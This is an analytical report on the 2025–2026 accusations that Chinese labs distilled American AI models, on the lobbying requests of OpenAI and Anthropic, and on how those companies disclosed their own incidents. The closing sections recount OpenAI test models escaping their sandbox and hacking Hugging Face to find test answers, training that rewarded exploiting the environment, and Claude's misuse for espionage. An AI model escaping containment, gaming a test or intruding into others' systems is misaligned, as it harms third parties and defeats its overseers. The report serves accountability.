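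Beren points to an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a reasoning model directly from V3-Base by reinforcement learning, without any starter examples. The experiment shows that copied reasoning traces aren't essential, but it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek's model benefited from American ones in other ways. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the *Nature* paper's referees, explained that the method needed "a decent guesser" to start with. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* adds that V3-Base may have become a decent guesser partly by learning from other models' answers on the web. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that he says prefers distilling from models to collecting data from people, so he has an interest in the question.

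Laboratory experiments give more exact numbers, but these depend heavily on how capable the student model was at the start. *The Distillation Game* (2026) used answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini to train a small Llama model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and the model's scores in school mathematics rose greatly. *DistillGuard* (2026) used a more capable student and a teacher from the same model family, and found almost no benefit. Rawat and colleagues trained students to test their detection method, and those students' gains fell in between.

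| Student | Teacher | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.76% | 53.57% | *The Distillation Game* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 1.01% | 16.33% | *The Distillation Game* |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GPT-OSS-120B | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 39.8% | 53.4% | Rawat and colleagues |
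| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-14B | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 68.4% | 67.8% | *DistillGuard* |

The jump from under 1 per cent to over 53 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because Meta's own instruction-trained version of the same Llama model scored about 77 per cent on GSM8K in Rawat and colleagues' tests. Much of what the untuned model gained from Claude was probably the ability to answer questions in the expected way, which leading Chinese laboratories can already teach their models.

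The benefit of copying may also disappear later in training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5 models performed the same after reinforcement learning whether or not researchers had first trained them on a teacher's reasoning. A small Llama model kept an advantage from learning on full reasoning traces, but not from learning on summaries alone. This suggests that a developer loses more when someone extracts its model's hidden reasoning than when they collect ordinary explanations. However, these student models are all tiny by commercial standards. Z.AI's delayed model has about 3 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as the small Llama, and nobody has published a comparable experiment at that size.

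Test scores may also overstate what a student has learned. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation is known to work badly over long tasks, even when it brings benchmark scores close to the teacher's. A student trained mostly on a teacher's correct work may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. The White House was careful on this point in April 2026, describing models that "appear to match" American capabilities, in the words of Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The paper on financial markets concludes that how much of a leading model's value a competitor can recover by copying is an open empirical question.

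The changing gap between American and Chinese models doesn't settle the matter either. SCSP compares the two countries' best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Its estimates, read from a chart, put the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3 imply a lead of 5 points.

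Most of the narrowing had happened by January 2025, a few months after the agencies' date for the start of DeepSeek's campaign. The gap then grew again during 2025, when, according to the agencies, more Chinese companies were copying American models. This timing is only weak evidence against the claim that distillation was the core of China's progress, because some campaigns may have started before anyone noticed them, one new release can move the gap by several points, and American developers might have pulled further ahead if nobody had copied their models. SCSP itself concludes that benchmark data can't separate China's own progress from the gains due to distillation.

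### The delays of late 2026

A better test would be to stop a lab from copying and measure how much its progress slowed. The Reuters report of November 2026 seems to describe a similar case. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but did not. One source said the company had then hoped to finish it by the end of the year, but new US restrictions on computing power could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least a year if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Constantin estimates that this would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027.

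Reuters presented the delays as evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards had slowed Chinese AI development, which may well be true. But Chinese laboratories have also faced a new American chip rule since 19 November. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), anyone who supplies American chips to an overseas data centre now needs an export licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. If a laboratory lost access to both its rented chips and the American models it distilled at about the same time, its delay can't show how much it depended on either.

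The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported that GLM-5.5 was late, so the rule probably explains little of the delay up to then. Reuters' source blamed the safeguards, but only "partly", and large models often run late for ordinary engineering reasons. Moonshot's longer interval was a forecast of what would happen if it lost its chips, so it doesn't measure the effect of blocked copying.

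The two causes also affect each other, because a laboratory that can't copy needs more chips. Lambert describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute", so the same safeguard could delay a laboratory with plenty of chips by a few weeks and one with few chips by many months. The share of the delay that comes from blocked copying may therefore depend on how many chips a laboratory has. If Moonshot has really switched to Google's and Meta's models, it has also still had models to copy.

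Moonshot's earlier success has two competing explanations. The American agencies emphasised the Claude data behind Kimi K3, while The Information reported, according to Cornelißen, that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive. Both could be true, in which case neither fully explains the model.

Comparing the two companies over the next year might be more informative. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips abroad, whereas Z.AI has begun to use its own data centre with Chinese chips. If Z.AI had enough chips and still fell behind, blocked copying would be a more likely cause. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model. The company says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times its size.

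Even a clear result for these companies might not apply to larger ones. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete end to distillation would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than big technology companies with their own data. Z.AI and Moonshot are independent, so their delays are a poor guide to how much Alibaba would lose.

The table rates the public evidence for each claim as of early December 2026.

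| Claim | Best evidence | Main weakness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| People copied American models on a large scale | Reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; sources close to Z.AI and Moonshot | Nobody outside the developers has verified the counts | Strong |
| The named companies were responsible | Accusations from more than one developer; the agencies' advisory; the sources close to Z.AI and Moonshot | Unpublished records; uncertain independence and wrong dates in the advisory | Fairly strong for Moonshot and Z.AI; moderate for DeepSeek's later models, Alibaba and MiniMax; weak for StepFun and for the original R1 |
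| Copying explains much of their progress | Gains in small experiments; reported delays at Z.AI and Moonshot | Gains that depend on the student and may not last; chip restrictions at the same time | Weak for a main cause; moderate for some benefit |

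## What did the companies ask for, and what did Washington do?

OpenAI and Anthropic often combined their accounts of Chinese wrongdoing with requests to the government. The table lists the main requests they made between March 2025 and June 2026. "Closed" models are those whose weights the developer keeps private.

| Document | Date | Request | Who would gain | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
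| OpenAI's submission to the White House | March 2025 | Relief from state AI laws | AI developers | States and the residents their laws would protect |
| OpenAI's submission to the White House | March 2025 | Continued freedom to train on copyrighted works | AI developers | Authors and publishers |
| OpenAI's submission to the White House | March 2025 | A looser Diffusion Rule without country caps | Chipmakers; American AI companies selling abroad | Huawei and other Chinese suppliers |
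| OpenAI's submission to the White House | March 2025 | No Chinese equipment or risky Chinese models in friendly countries' data centres | American AI developers and chipmakers | DeepSeek, Huawei and customers who want cheaper products |
| Anthropic's comment to the Commerce Department | April 2025 | More chips for countries that reach security agreements with Washington | Those countries; chipmakers | Countries without an agreement |
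| Anthropic's comment to the Commerce Department | April 2025 | Review of orders smaller than 1,700 H100s | American developers short of chips | Nvidia; small foreign buyers |
| Anthropic's comment to the Commerce Department | April 2025 | More money for BIS | American developers | Smugglers; taxpayers |
| OpenAI's memo to the House China committee | February 2026 | Help against distillation | Developers of closed models | DeepSeek; unauthorised resellers |
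| OpenAI's letter to congressional leaders | May 2026 | A government supply of computing power for AI | OpenAI and other suppliers | Taxpayers; other buyers of scarce chips |
| Anthropic's letter to two senators | June 2026 | Stronger export controls on chips | American developers | Nvidia; Chinese AI companies |
| Anthropic's letter to two senators | June 2026 | Shared intelligence about distillers, and penalties for them | Developers of closed models | Alibaba and other accused companies |

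In its February memo, OpenAI told the committee that distillers were using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past its defences, the Taipei Times reported. By telling Congress this, OpenAI was implicitly asking for help.

The two companies wanted different things from the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and put most of them in the middle one. Lehane (2025) asked the White House to keep the tiers but move any country that committed to "democratic AI principles" into the top one. Only countries that had let controlled chips leak to China would stay in the middle. He described the aim partly in sales terms, as winning as much as possible of a "Total Addressable Market" covering the whole world except China and its few allies.

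Anthropic also wanted trusted countries to get more chips through agreements between governments, but with closer checks on small orders. Under the rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. A smuggler with ten shell companies could therefore collect 17,000 chips without review. A lower threshold would make this harder, but a university or hospital placing an honest order would also have to wait for a licence.

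### Which requests depended on the accusations?

OpenAI would have made most of its 2025 requests even if DeepSeek had never released R1. Lehane wrote that the proposals came from OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, except for the copyright proposal, which updated it. OpenAI first published that policy paper on 13 January 2025, a week before R1 came out.

DeepSeek's success made the old requests sound more urgent, and OpenAI used it to argue for fewer compulsory rules on itself. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that such laws gave China an advantage because they were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. He proposed that companies tell the federal government about AI risks on a "purely voluntary" basis in return for relief from state rules, including protection from liability.

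One of Lehane's requests did rely on his allegations about DeepSeek. He wanted data centres in friendly countries to exclude Chinese-made equipment and models that violated users' privacy, and he had already told the White House that DeepSeek threatened users' privacy. He left out the distillation claim, which this request didn't need.

In OpenAI's letter of May 2026, Lehane (2026) asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to secure "strategic compute", a standing supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff that the government could use to run the most advanced models. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. He gave the example of a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had been ready to run OpenAI's o3 model when the laboratory got access to the model. He warned about unnamed adversaries but did not mention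 China, DeepSeek or distillation. OpenAI would probably profit from such a reserve, since it sells models to the government.

Anthropic's requests are harder to separate from its accusations. If nobody were smuggling chips, there would be little reason to review small orders or to give BIS more money for enforcement. But there was good evidence of smuggling from other sources, so those requests did not depend on Anthropic's own examples, several of which were wrong or irrelevant. Anthropic had also asked for strong chip controls before it made its accusations of copying. Only its requests for intelligence about distillers and penalties for them depended on the copying.

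### Washington loosens chip controls, then tightens them

In its first response, the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would scrap the Diffusion Rule, two weeks after Anthropic filed its comment and two days before the rule was to take effect. Anthropic had wanted a stricter version and OpenAI a looser one, so neither got what it had asked for, although the decision did remove the country caps, as OpenAI had wanted. The administration later moved further from Anthropic's position by allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

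In July 2025, the Senate also rejected a policy OpenAI had wanted, voting 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. OpenAI did better on copyright. In September 2026, the Justice Department defended training as fair use, which was close to what Lehane had wanted, although the courts will decide the question.

The Commerce Department tightened the chip rules on 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described a 132-page rule meant to stop companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centres. Chip exporters and data centres must find out who owns or controls their customers. Sellers also need new licences to supply advanced chips to five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and have 90 days to obtain them for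 pending sales.

The rule resembles parts of both companies' proposals. It treats third countries as routes to China, as Anthropic had urged. But it selects those five for their risk of diversion and leaves most others alone, which is closer to Lehane's idea of a small middle tier.

The resemblance doesn't show that either company influenced the rule. In the eighteen months between Anthropic's comment and the rule, prosecutors brought several smuggling cases and officials investigated Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive resigned days before the rule was issued, amid questions about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Commerce issued the measure as an "interim final rule", which let it skip the usual public comment period, so there are no public comments on a draft to show who asked for which provision.

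Congress was also moving towards tighter export controls. The House passed its annual defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. By early December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to add three export-control bills to the final version, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad. Another, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

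The third measure, the Chip Security Act, addresses smuggling most directly. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. If it works, it will give officials better evidence of smuggling than Anthropic could gather from news reports.

Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and one of the two senators to whom Anthropic had addressed its letter about Alibaba, gave the last approval the bills needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that he first signalled his support on 3 December. That was almost six months after he received Anthropic's letter, so the letter may not have prompted it, and shortly before the televised hearing at which Jensen Huang testified about smuggling.

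Like the AI developers, Nvidia has lobbied on chips. Faisal reports that in 2025 the company, with the White House's backing, lobbied to have a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the measure, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose him.

### The White House memo

The White House accepted much of the companies' account of distillation. In a memo of 23 April 2026, its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns against American models. He said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he promised to share information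 about the campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate, and work with them on defences. He committed only to "explore" punitive measures.

Some evidence suggests that the companies' reports influenced the memo and what followed it. Anthropic had used the phrase "industrial-scale campaigns" two months earlier. On 24 April, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three laboratories that Anthropic had named in February. This overlap is stronger evidence of influence than the timing. But Kratsios wrote that the government had its own information, and he didn't say where it came from. The White House did not respond when ASIS International asked about its work with the private sector.

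In two cases, the government had begun to act before a company publicly asked it to. Anthropic's June letter asked for intelligence sharing, which Kratsios had promised in the memo seven weeks earlier. Lehane's letter on computing power cited a news report that the White House had already approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI.

The memo did not take up Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthened the case for export controls. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* said the memo needed further policy on the link between distillation and access to chips, and specific ways to hold distillers accountable. It also noted that President Trump was due to visit China in mid-May and that export controls would likely be on the agenda. The administration may not have wanted to commit itself before the trip.

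Developers could not easily coordinate, because American antitrust law limits agreements among competitors. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compared lists of suspicious accounts and then all closed those accounts, they might stop a distiller, but a rejected customer could claim that they had conspired to refuse it service. According to Just Security, such narrow sharing would probably be lawful, but companies' lawyers are likely to remain cautious without official guidance.

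Members of both parties introduced a bill to allow more sharing, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. In October another bipartisan group proposed that the government's standards agency develop guidance on distillation. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, quoted a sponsor of that proposal saying it was "incredibly expensive" for American AI companies to stay ahead, which is an argument about the companies' costs as much as national security.

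### The model theft bill

H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would go further than the memo. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026. It covers only closed models owned by Americans, so it would not help American developers who publish their models' weights.

This bill is fairly directly linked to the companies' complaints. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* cites Bloomberg's description of it as Congress's first major step to address worries raised by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including that cheaper Chinese copies would draw away their customers. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, lists John Moolenaar as an original cosponsor. He chairs the House China committee, which had received OpenAI's letter and memo. He may have needed little persuading, since he had criticized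 Chinese technology companies before OpenAI wrote to him.

According to Just Security, the government would have 180 days to identify who had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied the false accounts. It would report to Congress 30 days later, update the report annually for three years and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Officials would then vote on whether to add the companies to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their American assets. Just Security defends that discretion because a threat is useful in bargaining only if Washington can hold back when a company changes its behaviour.

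The investigation could supply evidence that the public debate lacks. Just Security, which supports tough action, acknowledges that the debate has relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied. Just Security calls for the government to determine how much each Chinese lab depends on distillation.

But the government might publish the companies' claims under its own name. In Taiwan, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reported criticism that the list could rest on AI companies' disclosures instead of independently verified evidence. Critics wanted Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. Without one, for example, OpenAI could confidentially accuse DeepSeek, officials could add DeepSeek to the list, and OpenAI could then cite the listing as confirmation.

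The critics also objected that the bill relies too heavily on violations of terms of service to define an attack. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a developer could expose more conduct to federal sanctions by editing its own contract. The proposed alternative would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. That definition would cover the campaigns Anthropic described but not a researcher who uses a real name and breaks a clause about competing products.

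Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, similarly proposes sanctioning industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself. He argues that stopping distillation completely, if that were possible, would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of every other developer. He still considers the fraud serious and thinks existing law is enough to punish it.

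The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security said the bill might become part of the defence bill, but it is not one of the three export-control measures that Faisal describes. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, and it had not become law more than seven months after the committee vote.

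### DeepSeek stays off the Entity List

The clearest case of restraint involved DeepSeek, the company OpenAI had complained about most. Reuters reported in June 2026 that officials from several agencies had agreed in 2025 to put DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on the Entity List, but that the administration had not gone ahead because it was wary of increasing tensions with Beijing. Stan (2026) notes in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that such agreements normally lead to a listing.

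The officials may not have based their decision on distillation. A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations, which would be enough reason to list the company even if it had never copied anything. Neither the approval nor the delay is therefore evidence of whether the government had confirmed or rejected OpenAI's account. The report came a week after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, but the agencies had made their decision the year before.

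Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List might not have done much to stop it from copying American models. Its American suppliers would have needed licences that are hard to get, but its staff could still have reached Claude or ChatGPT through a proxy service. Zhipu is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee points out, yet Anthropic counted millions of exchanges by Zhipu in the summer of 2026.

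Officials became more threatening in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark can mean a pattern that a developer deliberately hides in its model's output, but Bessent may have meant only a resemblance. The next day Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026).

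### The House report of November

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation began that April and covered the models' origins, their training and possible unauthorised distillation.

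The committees adopted the companies' strongest claim, finding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The public evidence for that is weak, and the committees did not design their main document requests to test it. They asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their own use of Chinese models. The committees' sources on distillation were the September advisory, classified briefings and conversations with leading AI developers. Some of the same evidence may have reached them twice, directly from the developers and through the agencies. The report's classified annex could contain independent evidence.

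According to the same finding, American firms are also helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, so false accounts are not the only source.

The recommendations include sharing threat information and penalizing illicit extraction, both of which Anthropic had requested in June. But the first group is headed "Build the American Alternative". The committees found that the United States had no open-weight models (which anyone can download) that could compete with China's on price and performance. Better American open-weight models would reduce reliance on China but would also compete with the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

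### What speaking out cost

Anthropic's public quarrel with Nvidia in 2025 was risky because Nvidia makes some of the chips Anthropic uses. Chips were scarce, and a supplier can make a troublesome customer wait longer for them. The quarrel doesn't seem to have done lasting damage, though. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that ran on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic also used chips made by Google and Amazon, so offending Nvidia was less risky for it than for a company with only one supplier.

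Anthropic gave up more by barring companies under Chinese control from using Claude. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February 2026 that the ban had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. A loss of $300 million, for example, would have been about 6 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at over $5 billion shortly before the ban. The figure also had some political value, since Amodei offered it as proof of Anthropic's commitment to national security during a dispute with the Pentagon.

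China has also threatened to retaliate. In July, Beijing called the chip measures in the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, it warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so they have few sales there to lose. Retaliation could still affect them indirectly, for example by making chips or data centre equipment more expensive.

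The direct cost of the controls Anthropic asked for would fall mainly on other companies. Chip companies have more to lose. Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in one quarter of 2026, according to Faisal, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue for the year.

These costs are evidence against self-interest only if the companies could have expected to lose more than they gained. Anthropic's ban partly meets this condition. It protected Anthropic's business by keeping out some potential distillers, but it also covered any company under Chinese control, including retailers and game studios that would never build a rival to Claude. A company interested only in profit could have barred the AI laboratories and kept the other customers. The wider ban makes it more likely that Anthropic believed its warnings about China,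 though it may also have hoped that giving up those customers would make Washington take the warnings more seriously.

However, the ban was a decision about customers, and Anthropic could have reported distillation without it. Writing to two senators about Alibaba cost Anthropic very little by comparison. OpenAI's letters about DeepSeek also cost little. They put no large supplier relationship at risk, and they served OpenAI's interests at a time when it was losing its price advantage to cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI's known costs are too small to count as evidence against a self-interested motive.

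## How did the same companies report their own failures?

Admitting a failure usually harms a developer more than accusing a foreign rival does, because customers may leave, victims may sue and legislators may write new rules. To avoid picking only embarrassing or only flattering examples, this section covers failures of OpenAI's or Anthropic's own systems or products for which there is public evidence of when the company found out and when, if ever, it first told the government. The two cases from 2026 only partly meet these criteria, because the date of first contact with officials is uncertain.

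| Failure | Who noticed first | When the company knew | First report to government | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum | Unclear | By April 2023 | None known by July 2024 | July 2024, from The New York Times |
| A Chinese group's use of Claude for espionage | Anthropic | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | 13 November 2025, from Anthropic |
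| OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 20 July 2026, with warning signs from late May | Probably the week of 20 July 2026 | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude models' intrusions into outside systems | Unclear | By 30 July 2026 for the first ones disclosed | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September 2026, from Anthropic |

### The intruder in OpenAI's forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details of how the company designed its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Metz (2024) of The New York Times revealed this in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, relying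 on two unnamed people who knew about the incident.

According to Metz, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the theft a threat to national security. The first reason explains why they didn't warn customers, but the second is a poor reason for not telling the FBI, which is better placed than a software company to find out whether an intruder works for a foreign state.

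After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him, for reasons the two sides dispute. A spokeswoman told Metz that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined. This confirmation came about 15 months after OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion, when a newspaper was about to publish the story.

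OpenAI probably broke no law by staying silent. State laws on data breaches mainly protect personal information, and no American law on AI incidents existed in 2023.

### A Chinese group's use of Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and the group broke into a small number of its targets. Anthropic published its findings on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

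This was a failure of Anthropic's product, because Claude is supposed to refuse such work. But Anthropic detected the misuse itself, and no outsider is known to have forced it to publish. It wrote that it spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, and that during this time it closed accounts, notified affected organisations and "coordinated with authorities". By that account, it told the authorities within ten days of detecting the misuse, although it did not name them and outsiders can't check the figure. It told the public about two months after detection.

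Anthropic withheld the names of the targets and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that would have let other companies look for the same intruders. The day after publication, it corrected one of its more alarming statements, that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had actually made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

This failure was easier to admit than most because Anthropic could present itself as the company that had caught foreign spies, and the story supported the warnings about China it was already giving Washington. But the report also helped people who wanted stricter rules for Anthropic. In August 2026, dozens of civil-society groups cited the misuse of Claude in Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*, a letter asking Congress for binding federal oversight of AI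 developers.

### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it meant to keep the models off the internet. They got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. They obtained some private data, passwords and keys, and also broke into part of OpenAI's own research network.

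Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had attacked it, and The National (2026) quoted its statement that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote, in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. The attorneys general relied on press reports, but nothing OpenAI has published contradicts their account.

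Accounts differ on how and when OpenAI found out about its role. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that two people told Reuters OpenAI had realised on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its announcement. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, one day after it found out by its own account and five days after by the account given to Reuters.

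In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It also acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack by the time the two companies talked. The statement did not mention the FBI.

It is harder to tell when OpenAI first informed the government. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published the week of OpenAI's announcement. If the spokesperson was right, OpenAI made contact less than a week after the date it says it understood what had happened. But the spokesperson named no agency and gave no date. The FBI declined to tell The National whether OpenAI had contacted it.

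By 23 July, Michael Kratsios of the White House had been briefed on the incident, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The briefing could have come from OpenAI, the FBI or Hugging Face.

### The warnings since May

Whether OpenAI was quick to report depends on when it knew. In late May one of its teams saw an agent, a copy of a model working on a task by itself, exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet when it should not have been able to. In early July the agents' activity disabled an internal service. The security team opened an incident on 5 July and repaired the service, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the messages between agents, and that nobody yet understood what the behaviour meant.

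The reporting lag is a few days if counted from 20 July, at least two weeks from 5 July, and about eight weeks from late May. The 20 July date is fairer for judging whether executives hid an attack on another company, because there is no evidence that they knew of one before mid-July. To judge what officials could have learned from OpenAI, it is fairer to count from late May. A report in early June that models were getting out of their test environments would have been useful to the government and to companies that might be affected, such as Hugging Face.

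OpenAI was candid about much of this in August, disclosing findings that a company trying only to protect its reputation would have left out. It admitted that its escalation had been weak and that early signs should have prompted a faster response. It had not run its monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests, and the version it was using by August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported OpenAI's admission that its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing and exploiting their surroundings.

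But later accounts revealed more than OpenAI had first reported. On 21 July OpenAI described an attack on one company. A week later it added that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and "a few" more in other tests. On 26 August it disclosed the earlier signs. In early September, according to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case from May in which agents had hijacked a German website. OpenAI may not have known about the German case when it wrote its earlier statements. If it did, it left out an earlier instance of its agents interfering with someone else's system.

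OpenAI also disclosed one containment failure voluntarily. On 20 July, the day before it acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, it said that another unreleased model had got out of its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that OpenAI had paused the model. This disclosure is less impressive because OpenAI says it traced the Hugging Face attack to its models on the same day.

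### Letters from Congress and the states

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington while the story was breaking. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported on 28 July that he was there to push for the speedy release of the company's latest model. Axios described this as the model that had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI said the same day that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

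Politicians from both parties soon demanded more information. On 31 July Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. On 3 August the 15 attorneys general, all Republicans, told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop testing its models' hacking skills in this way until it showed that it could do so safely.

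The most detailed request came on 10 August from 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas. Their letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) contained 23 questions and asked OpenAI to release its logs. The members asked how often in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had exceeded its authority, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to any government body. They also asked whether OpenAI had rules on when to notify law enforcement, and whether it had told any agency about this incident.

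They wanted answers by 24 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly by referring them to a conference talk, its 26 August blog post and outside reports. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" on 2 September. OpenAI had not released the logs or named any law enforcement or government agency with which it had shared information. It had acknowledged earlier incidents in May and June in a footnote but had not described or counted them. It had not addressed reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

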